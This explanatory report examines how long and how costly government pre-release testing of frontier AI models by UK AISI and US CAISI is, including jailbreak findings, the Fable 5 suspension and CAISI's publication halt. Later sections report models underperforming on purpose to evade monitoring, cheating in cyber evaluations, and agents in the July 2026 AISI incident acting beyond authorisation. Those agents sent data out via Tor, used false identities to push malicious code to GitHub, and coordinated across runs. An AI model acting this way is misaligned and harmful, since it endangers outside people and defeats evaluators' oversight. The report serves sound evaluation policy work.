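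AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave it models with reduced safeguards and let it read the step-by-step reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger. This was more access than is provided for in the published terms of any agreement. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses over repeated rounds of testing. In response, OpenAI changed its products, its policy enforcement, and the training of its classifiers, the programs that screen messages for harmful content.

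Both institutes also tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, and ways to disguise harmful requests. Anthropic changed the design of the system as well as individual filters. A redesign presumably takes longer than a software patch, so the one business day OpenAI took is a poor guide to repair times in general. A redesign also needs another round of tests, since a change that stops one attack may leave a similar one open.

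These accounts come from the companies and AISI, and no outsider has confirmed how well the repairs worked.

### Who decides on release, and have findings delayed one?

The developer decides whether to release a model, and the Sonnet evaluation shows that a bad result need not stop a launch. Most of the publicly known jailbreaks that CAISI tried got past the safeguards it tested. AISI could also routinely bypass the safeguards, using public methods and its own. Neither institute had set a passing score, and Anthropic released the model after receiving these findings. The institutes pointed out that other models had similar weaknesses and that a developer can use other protections against misuse, so the release was not necessarily reckless.

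No public account of the 2024 and 2025 tests describes a developer postponing a launch because of a finding, though such a delay might not become public, especially if the developer had not announced a date. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues more broadly that the US system for vetting models has little influence over outcomes. The 2025 repairs count against the strongest version of that claim, but they are evidence of better security, not delayed releases.

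### What becomes of the findings

The developer gets the most useful findings privately. A detailed description of a jailbreak helps the developer fix it, but would also help an attacker if it were public.

Developers publish some information about an evaluation in system cards, which describe a model and the tests it has undergone, but they decide how much to include. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the tests by the US and UK institutes but leaves out the results, which appeared in the government report 13 days after the model's release. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* also records that the institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet, and their report followed 28 days after release. Both intervals run from the release date, so they do not measure how long the institutes took to report after testing.

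Governments can also publish their findings as trends across many models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and that in 2025 a model completed expert-level cyber tasks for the first time in AISI's tests. Such reports help officials plan and reveal less about any one company, but a customer deciding whether to use a particular model needs results for that model.

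### Why CAISI stopped publishing its assessments

According to a *Wall Street Journal* story republished by the Hindustan Times, White House officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, but the centre kept testing models and working with other agencies. The White House also had CAISI remove its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

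Officials have not given a detailed public reason for the halt. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* links the decision to growing concern that criminals or hostile states could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. According to the *Journal*'s unnamed sources, some officials saw the halt as a sign that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluations. Others complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together.

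The security concern is a good reason to withhold some findings but a weaker reason to stop all assessments. In 2024 AISI kept its biology results private and published the rest. CAISI could presumably do the same with a dangerous cyber finding, although deciding what is safe to publish takes time and officials may disagree.

The halt was not complete. On 23 July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot AI was due to let anyone download it. In AISI's 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. CAISI could therefore still publish cyber results for a Chinese model, but this doesn't show that it could publish an assessment of an unreleased American one. In November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing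 its research.

Members of both parties in Congress objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. He supported a role for the NSA in testing but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure models.

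Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to provide by 1 September the "specific justifications" for blocking the reports, removing the documents on testing agreements and ousting two CAISI directors. He also cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though it was supposed to publish such evaluations where appropriate under the administration's AI Action Plan.

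Outside Congress, OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's role and give it more resources. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that officials should openly explain decisions of such public consequence. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI at the time of the halt, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models.

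## How long have the reviews on record taken?

For most models that governments have tested, the release date is public but the date evaluators first got the model is not, so the length of the access window is unknown in almost every case. In the table, a "stated" figure comes from a developer, an institute or a news outlet, and an "inferred" figure comes from subtracting one date from another.

| Model | Government evaluator | Start of access | Release | Access window | Added delay |
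|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CAISI and AISI | Unknown | 22 October 2024 (stated) | Unknown | Unknown |
| o1 | CAISI and AISI | Unknown | 5 December 2024 (stated) | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-5 | AISI | Unknown; joint work began in May 2025 (stated) | August 2025 (stated) | Under four months (inferred) | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | Unknown | Spring 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
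| Claude Fable 5 | US government and AISI | Weeks before launch (stated) | 9 June 2026 (stated) | Unknown number of weeks | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | CAISI and AISI | Unknown | Preview 26 June, public release 9 July 2026 (stated) | Unknown | 13 days if OpenAI would otherwise have released it publicly on 26 June (inferred) |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI, perhaps with others | Unknown | From 3 September 2026, in stages (stated) | Unknown | Some weeks, which OpenAI attributes to its own security work (stated); government share unknown |
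| Gemini 4 Argon | Unknown | Unknown | Announced 30 September 2026, with limited access (stated) | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The GPT-5 review comes closest to having a documented length. OpenAI says that its work with AISI started in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations for AISI to test. But that period covers work on the safeguards of both products. AISI may have received GPT-5 at any point during it, so its access to the model could have been much shorter than the table's upper limit.

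For Claude Mythos Preview, the only publicly known interval is the six days between Anthropic's announcement and AISI's findings. If automated tests still took AISI the one to two weeks it had planned for in 2024, AISI probably had the model before the announcement.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity.

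In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, the US government worked with AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's staff to attack the model's safeguards "for thousands of hours in total", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). That total combines the hours of every tester, so it does not show how long the testing lasted. For example, 25 people working 40 hours a week would reach 2,000 hours in two weeks.

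On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the export control directive at 5:21pm Washington time, and it took effect immediately. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive.

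Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. At first, SiliconANGLE (2026) connected the concern with a launch-day post by Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team. Davies wrote that his team had developed a jailbreak "within a few hours of access", which got harmful answers to single questions. Anthropic later said instead that the government had acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

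The administration accused Anthropic of "recklessness". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more powerful model. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed no such abilities. In its own tests, eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

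A repair and a retest ended the suspension. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. That finding would support Anthropic's view that the original fault was small, but only Anthropic has reported it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a similar account, writing that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

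On the day the controls ended, Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their tests. It presented these commitments as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation. It is unclear whether officials had made them a condition of ending the controls.

The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Press accounts round this period to two weeks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*) or three (*Fable’s Return and Fallout*). A group of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 sooner, after the government approved it on 26 June.

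The developer and the US government took these 18 days to agree on a fault, fix it and test the fix. Such timings are rarely made public, though both sides had unusually strong reasons to hurry in this case. The 18 days don't count as added delay in the sense used here, because Fable 5 was already on sale.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI was preparing its own release while Fable 5 was offline. It opened a limited preview of the GPT-5.6 models, of which Sol is the most capable, on 26 June and released them to the public on 9 July. Several news outlets reported that the government had held back the launch, but the White House denied giving or withholding permission.

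OpenAI's own announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), is the best evidence on the cause. The company says it showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. "At their request", it began with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. It added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and from people defending computer networks.

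In the same announcement, OpenAI also wrote that it chose stronger safeguards and a phased release because of the jump in capability and because it could not foresee every way people might misuse the model. So the government's request explains why the launch began with a small group known to officials, but OpenAI might have released the model in stages anyway.

Sources disagree more about how the preview ended. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, from one unnamed source, that the administration gave OpenAI a "green light" after further testing by CAISI and meetings with officials. OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A White House official rejected the description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. Quartz (2026) still wrote that the administration had "approved" the release,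 but Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* noted that no US authority had publicly confirmed this.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The White House official was describing the law, and Executive Order 14409 does rule out mandatory licensing, while the source was describing how OpenAI waited until officials had finished their questions. OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, so it had good reason to take a voluntary request seriously. Government review most likely caused at least part of the staged release, without any legal order.

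Neither institute's access window is public. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it gave AISI early access and that the two went through several rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI fixed them, but it does not date the rounds. The card's section on outside cyber tests has no entry for CAISI, although the card for the previous model, GPT-5.5, had one. CAISI's was reportedly the government cyber evaluation that mattered most to the timing.

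OpenAI is more precise about private testers, saying that four red-teaming organisations got access on 3 June, 23 days before the preview and 36 days before the public release. Some customers may have had a version for longer. Pietro Schirano, who runs the software company MagicPath, wrote in July that he had been testing the model "for months", according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). He may have begun with an early checkpoint, and his remark doesn't show when governments got access.

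### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next major model, Astra, came out late, and this time the company gave its own reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems.

OpenAI then found early evidence of a second problem, that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its internal safety policy. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI disclosed the possibility on 7 August and said it would slow development until it had suitable safeguards, as its policy required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*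 (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI attributes the delay to work on protections against cyber misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. A spokesperson quoted in Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (2026) said the release was late by "a certain number of weeks", but did not give the number. The spokesperson attributed the delay first to the pause after the Hugging Face incident and then to the extra time OpenAI took over safety.

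In a separate pause that summer, OpenAI held back a large training run until 28 August. That run was for future versions of Astra, so its restart does not mark the end of work on the version that OpenAI released a few days later.

Governments did test Astra in the meantime. Forkast, a trade publication, reported in August that OpenAI was working with AISI and other government agencies on further capability tests, and the Cabinet Office later confirmed that AISI had tested the model before its release. Forlini reported that the US government was also among the first testers with full access to Astra's cyber abilities, though OpenAI did not say which agency had access or whether it was carrying out an evaluation.

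OpenAI does not list any of this testing as a reason for the delay, though a finding by AISI could have prompted some of the extra safety work. The company had already stopped for its own reasons, which gave evaluators time to test without holding the company up. On the public evidence, Astra's delay came from OpenAI's own security work, and government testing may have added nothing to it.

OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and was due to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). On 28 September, 25 days after the release began, AISI published findings on how Astra behaved in simulated attacks. The date AISI finished testing is not public, so it is unknown how long AISI then took to publish.

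### Why release dates do not show the delay

The added delay for GPT-5.6 depends on what OpenAI would have done without the government's request, which the actual dates don't reveal:

| If, without the government's request, OpenAI would have… | Public release without review | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| skipped the preview and released to everyone on 26 June | 26 June | 13 days |
| run its own one-week preview from 26 June | 3 July | 6 days |
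| released to everyone a week before the preview | 19 June | 20 days |
| run the same 13-day preview | 9 July | 0 days |

The actual release date is 9 July in every row. Some evidence counts against the last row. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI had postponed the launch after the government raised cybersecurity concerns, and OpenAI said at the time that it would have preferred not to stagger the launch. But the government may not be responsible for all 13 days. The private red-teamers started on 3 June and worked for more than a month, so they were still testing when the preview opened, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. It might have wanted some of the extra time anyway. However, OpenAI also keeps testing its models after release, so unfinished tests would not necessarily have stopped it from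 launching earlier.

A staged release also delays some customers longer than others. OpenAI's chosen partners could use GPT-5.6 on 26 June, avoiding the 13-day wait. Security specialists outside Astra's first group of testers still had to wait for its advanced cyber features after the general release began.

Astra's dates are even harder to use. The first release came 27 days after OpenAI's warning on 7 August, but nobody outside the company knew the planned release date, and Astra's training had already been interrupted in July. Even if the total delay were known, it would combine time spent on OpenAI's own security work with any time that government testing added.

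### Complaints that evaluators get too little time

Evaluators have sometimes said they ran short of time. The clearest government example is still AISI's statement that a lack of time, among other things, limited its cyber testing of o1 in 2024.

The complaint became prominent in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for serious risks. Testers had previously had months, and one person who tested GPT-4 before its 2023 release recalled having six. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can explain shorter tests of known skills, but it is a weaker explanation when experts have to probe a model by hand. The report was mainly about OpenAI's own testing and its private testers, so it does not show that governments also lost time. OpenAI's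 collaboration with AISI on GPT-5 began in May 2025 and continued until the model's release.

More recent tests suggest that a short review can be enough to find a serious fault. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. A short review is much less useful for showing that no faults remain. OpenAI worked on fixes for the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI included this warning in the system card when it released the model, and said that outside testing would continue after the launch.

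Limited time is also a bigger problem if a model can hide its abilities. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI reports that when staff pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. An evaluator with several weeks can follow up a low score by reading the model's reasoning, changing the prompts and testing it again, but one with only a few days may have to accept the score.

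## What determines the time and cost of an evaluation?

Evaluators spend part of their access window running a model through tests and the rest preparing, checking and repeating those tests. They can estimate the running time and computing cost from a few numbers. How long the other work takes depends mostly on how many skilled people an institute has, and extra computers do little to speed it up.

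### Computing cost and running time

Developers usually charge for a model by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of a word. An agent uses tokens when it reads its instructions, reasons and writes commands. It also rereads much of its earlier work at every step, so a long attempt can use tens of millions of them. For a set of tests:

computing cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

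The running time depends on how many attempts evaluators can run at once, which is the number of parallel slots:

running time = total attempt-hours ÷ parallel slots

Suppose that evaluators want ten attempts at a task and each attempt takes 20 hours. Run one after another, the attempts take 200 hours, or more than eight days. With ten parallel slots they take 20 hours. Twenty slots would be no faster, because each attempt still takes 20 hours. Eight slots would take 40 hours, rather than the 25 hours obtained by dividing 200 by eight, because two attempts have to wait until the first eight finish.

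The token limit determines the maximum cost. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt for its simulated network attacks. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the ten attempts in the example would use at most one billion tokens and cost at most $5,000. Using a single price is a simplification, because developers usually charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads.

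AISI's actual costs were lower than this assumed price implies. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports the costs of cyber tests that AISI ran alongside Irregular, a security company. AISI's runs were limited to 50 million tokens each and cost about $10 on average, with every run under $60. A run that used the whole allowance therefore cost less than $1.20 per million tokens. At that rate, the ten network attempts would cost less than $1,200. Irregular limited its runs by the number of steps and paid up to $20 for most hard tasks, though a few runs cost nearly $100. These tests used models released up to November 2025, and newer models may cost more.

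A full set of tests is also fairly cheap at these prices. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's main set of cyber tasks, which had 71 challenges with five attempts at each. The resulting 355 runs per model would cost about $3,550 at $10 a run or $21,300 at $60. In a separate exercise, AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in its own research platform and used less than £1,000 worth of tokens in total.

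Costs could grow quickly as tasks get longer. In MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch in which models rebuild existing software, a recent model used up to one billion tokens on work that would take a human engineer weeks. A hypothetical set of 100 such tasks with ten attempts each would use up to a trillion tokens. At the assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost up to $5 million, or half of CAISI's annual budget.

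The formulas leave out most of the human work. The table separates the factors and shows where more parallel computing would help.

| Factor | What it adds | Would more parallel slots save time? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks and attempts | Tokens and attempt-hours | Yes |
| Task length and token limit | Tokens and longer attempts | Not within a single attempt |
| Elicitation | Staff time and trial runs | Partly |
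| Expert testing and review | Staff time | No |
| Building new tests | Months of work, mostly before the model arrives | No |
| Retesting a changed model | A repeat of some or all of the work | Partly |
| Secure facilities and clearances | Limits on who can work and where | No |

### How the computing budget changes the result

A token limit keeps a test affordable, but a model can then fail a task only because it ran out of tokens. AISI measured this effect in its July 2026 briefing, *More compute, more capability*. The news service MLex covered the briefing on 3 July 2026 in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, quoting AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

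In the main experiment behind the briefing, McFadyen and colleagues tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on tasks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They also used existing AISI results from cyber tests of an overlapping group of models. Each task had five attempts under each set of conditions. The token limits were 5 to 30 million in the main experiment, 50 million for the cyber challenges and 100 million for the network attack.

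They recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached its best score. For a task that a model either solves or fails, the score at any budget is then:

score at budget *t* = attempts that succeeded using *t* tokens or fewer ÷ all attempts

Evaluators can use one set of long runs to work out what the score would have been at every smaller token limit. In the cyber challenges, about 8% of tasks were solved only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens, and some needed as many as 50 million.

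AISI also estimated each model's 80% time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model has an 80% chance of completing.

| Measure | With fewer tokens | With more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of the best models on cyber challenges | About 2 hours at 2.5 million | About 14 hours at 50 million |
| Time horizon of one recent model | About 40 minutes at 2.5 million | About 4 hours at 50 million |
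| 32-step network attack | No model finished with less than 30 million | Some models finished within 100 million |

A government that saw only the results at 2.5 million tokens might conclude that the best models could reliably do about two hours of expert work. With the larger budget, the estimate is 14 hours, seven times higher. The higher estimate is less certain, though. The longest task in AISI's set in May was 12 hours, so unless AISI had since added longer ones, 14 hours is longer than any task it had tested.

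The token limit also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released in the year before the briefing, AISI's estimate of the growth in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third if growth is exponential. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so evaluators who keep the same limit for years will increasingly underestimate them.

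Larger token budgets give diminishing returns. In its work with Irregular, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, gaining another 5.4 points would require 100 million tokens, and gaining 5.4 more would require 200 million.

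Evaluators can check whether they stopped too early by looking at the last doubling. McFadyen and colleagues calculated the remaining growth at the limit as:

growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Growth is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 counts as weak. For example, if a model's score rises from 60% to 61% when the token budget is last doubled, growth is about 3.3, so the model could probably do better with more tokens. All ten models were still above the threshold on the cyber challenges at 50 million tokens, so even AISI's expensive tests gave only a lower bound on what these models could do.

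Larger token budgets help more on some tasks than on others. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, raising the limit from the usual maximum of about 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points. The gain was similarly small on medical questions, even though their usual limit is far lower. On difficult mathematics problems, a tenfold increase added about 12 points on average, but the gain varied widely. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code or trying out an attack. An institute could save money by using high limits only for those tasks.

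For cyber and software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled human would need. It described the relationship as a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^*k*, with *k* between about 0.7 and 1.0

AISI also gave rough examples: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These token counts grow faster than they would under the formula. Even with *k* = 1, a week-long task of 40 hours would need only 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, so probably tens or hundreds of millions. It is safer to treat the examples as a warning that long tasks are expensive than to plan a budget from them.

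Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, criticise tests that measure peak attacking ability with generous budgets, and argue for counting the cost too. A criminal may not bother with an attack that costs far more than it earns. Irregular has proposed a simple measure for this purpose:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

At very low budgets, the cost per success is high because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible one for estimating what an ordinary attacker could afford. A hostile state might spend much more, so evaluators concerned with national security also need results from high budgets.

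### Repeated attempts at a simulated network attack

AISI's 32-step exercise, The Last Ones, shows why one or two attempts are not enough. An agent starts with access to a small company network and tries to take over all of it. In April 2026, AISI ran Claude Mythos Preview on the exercise ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It finished in three of the ten attempts, and AISI said it was the first model to finish. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

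Suppose that a model's true chance of finishing is 30% on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. The chance that evaluators see no success in *n* attempts is 0.7ⁿ:

| Attempts | Chance of missing the ability entirely |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 3% |

An institute that had time for only one attempt would therefore probably have reported that Mythos Preview could not finish the attack. Counting completed steps reduces this problem, because a model that reaches step 22 is getting close. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an independent study of AI agents in simulated networks, also reports high variation between attempts.

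Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The improvement over the earlier checkpoint's three successes could easily be luck. If both checkpoints were equally capable, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time, given nine successes in twenty attempts. Cooling Tower, a second exercise that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, provides stronger evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint completed it in three of ten attempts, and the earlier one never did.

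AISI concluded that a model's capability can change meaningfully without a new release, so results from an early checkpoint may be out of date by launch. Repeating every test for each checkpoint would be safest, but it would be cheaper to repeat only those on which a small improvement would matter most, such as an attack the earlier version nearly completed.

In Cooling Tower, the earlier checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office network before it reached the industrial equipment, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack that equipment. Neither exercise has active defenders or penalises the agent for setting off alarms, so the successes don't show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

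Running attempts in parallel makes it practical to repeat such tests, but it doesn't replace longer attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Short attempts worked best for questions that a model can answer without tools. They helped least when the agent worked in an environment that changed as it acted, as a network does during an attack. Short attempts may all end before the difficult stage, so evaluators with only a day of access could run many of them and still not discover what the model can do in a week.

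### Work that computers do not speed up much

Elicitation takes staff time even when the methods are simple. McFadyen and colleagues used three: larger token budgets, summaries of earlier work so that the agent could continue after filling its memory, and repeated chances to submit an answer. On a test of expert knowledge, resubmission raised the score by 17 percentage points and the larger token budget raised it by 12. Telling the model whether each answer was correct increased the gain from resubmission further. The researchers deliberately kept the methods general. A team that tuned its software to one model and one kind of task might therefore get higher scores.

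Developers can save evaluators some of this work. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI non-public tools and details for the 2025 tests of their safeguards. Without such help, the evaluators would have to spend part of the access window working out how the safeguards operate.

Reviewing results can take longer than producing them. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 records of what agents did in its tests. Many records would fill dozens of printed pages. Even at five minutes each, one person would need about 530 hours, or 13 working weeks, to review them. AISI therefore analysed them systematically, looking for common faults such as refusals and errors in using tools.

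Cheating is another reason for evaluators to read the records. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the right answer in a way the evaluators did not intend may score highly without having the skill they wanted to measure. Software can flag suspicious runs, but a person still has to decide whether a success should count.

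A red team needs more time to get past a model's safeguards when those safeguards are better. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* uses the time AISI's team took to find a universal jailbreak as a sign that safeguards were improving. A developer that improves its safeguards may therefore need to allow more time for testing or accept a less conclusive result.

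New tests take the most preparation. By May 2026, models had become so good at AISI's cyber challenges that AISI had trouble measuring the best models. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with that limit, and the sixth on every attempt without it. AISI kept the low limit partly because it could no longer calculate time horizons without it.

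*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports a March 2026 finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that, in 18 months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack to completing more than half of it. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could do was doubling every 4.7 months. Its harder exercise, Zero Energy, took five months to build, and at that rate the length of tasks models could do would slightly more than double in that time.

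Evaluators also need a reliable estimate of how hard a long task is. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Timing three experts on a 12-hour task would take 36 hours of skilled work, if all three finished. An institute can do this work in advance, but if the available tests are too easy for a new model, evaluators may finish on time without being able to say how capable the model is.

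Secure facilities and security clearances add costs that are harder to measure. The classified tests allowed under the 2026 US agreements require cleared staff, suitable computers and secure access to the model, and Executive Order 14409 sets its own security conditions for early access. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including engineers, evaluators and cybersecurity specialists, about giving outsiders secure access to models. The protections they recommend would take less time to arrange if institutes and developers set them up once and reused them for every model. A specialist who still needs a clearance when the model arrives might miss a short access window.

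### The July 2026 incidents and stricter containment

An incident at AISI in July 2026 added to the preparation that cyber tests need. Staff had been comparing an existing simulated network with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. They had given the agents open internet access so the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It created false identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

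The agents used the internet connection that AISI had given them and had not broken out of their isolated computers. Nobody had told them to stay away from real people and organisations. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable without going beyond the exercise, but some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI found no evidence that this caused real-world harm.

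AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the affected machines. It spent the following hours and days reviewing all 122 runs with software and human experts. AISI did not say in its report when staff would regain access. It tested GPT-6 Astra before that model's release on 3 September, so if those tests took place after the incident, then judging by the dates, the pause lasted less than about five weeks for at least one of the most capable models.

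The incident also changed how AISI plans its tests. It is adding tighter network controls to its simulated attacks, and staff must now justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. A new system will monitor agents during each run and flag or block actions outside the exercise. Staff will also check that each task can be solved by the intended route. AISI is examining past evaluations for similar behaviour, which takes time from some of the experts who test new models.

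These precautions could affect the results as well as the schedule. A real attacker has internet access, so an agent without it might perform worse than it would in an attack. Giving the agent approved tools in advance would reduce the difference, but staff would have to guess what it might need. Live monitoring could limit the number of parallel slots if people have to respond to each warning.

Evaluators also need to keep parallel attempts separate. During the July tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. Ten attempts that share information are not independent, so the calculation of how likely evaluators are to miss an ability no longer works. Cooperation could also make the model look more reliable than it is on its own.

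AISI saw its own incident and the Hugging Face break-in earlier that month as examples of the same problem, in which capable agents with special access act beyond what their operators authorised. A government institute also benefits from fixing this because developers have less reason to hand over a model with its safeguards off if the evaluators cannot contain it.

### Money, staff and leadership

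AISI has much more money for this work than CAISI. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. The British science department, which then ran AISI, planned to spend £66 million on it in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the following four years (DSIT, 2025). At the exchange rate The New York Times used in May 2026, £60 million is about $80 million, which is consistent with the Associated Press's comparison. The New York Times's figure of £360 million for AISI is a total over several years.

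| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million planned | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Unknown |
| Work completed | More than 30 models tested | More than 40 evaluations |
| Leadership | Interim director in May 2026 | Acting director in November 2026 |
| Spending on model use | Unknown | Unknown |

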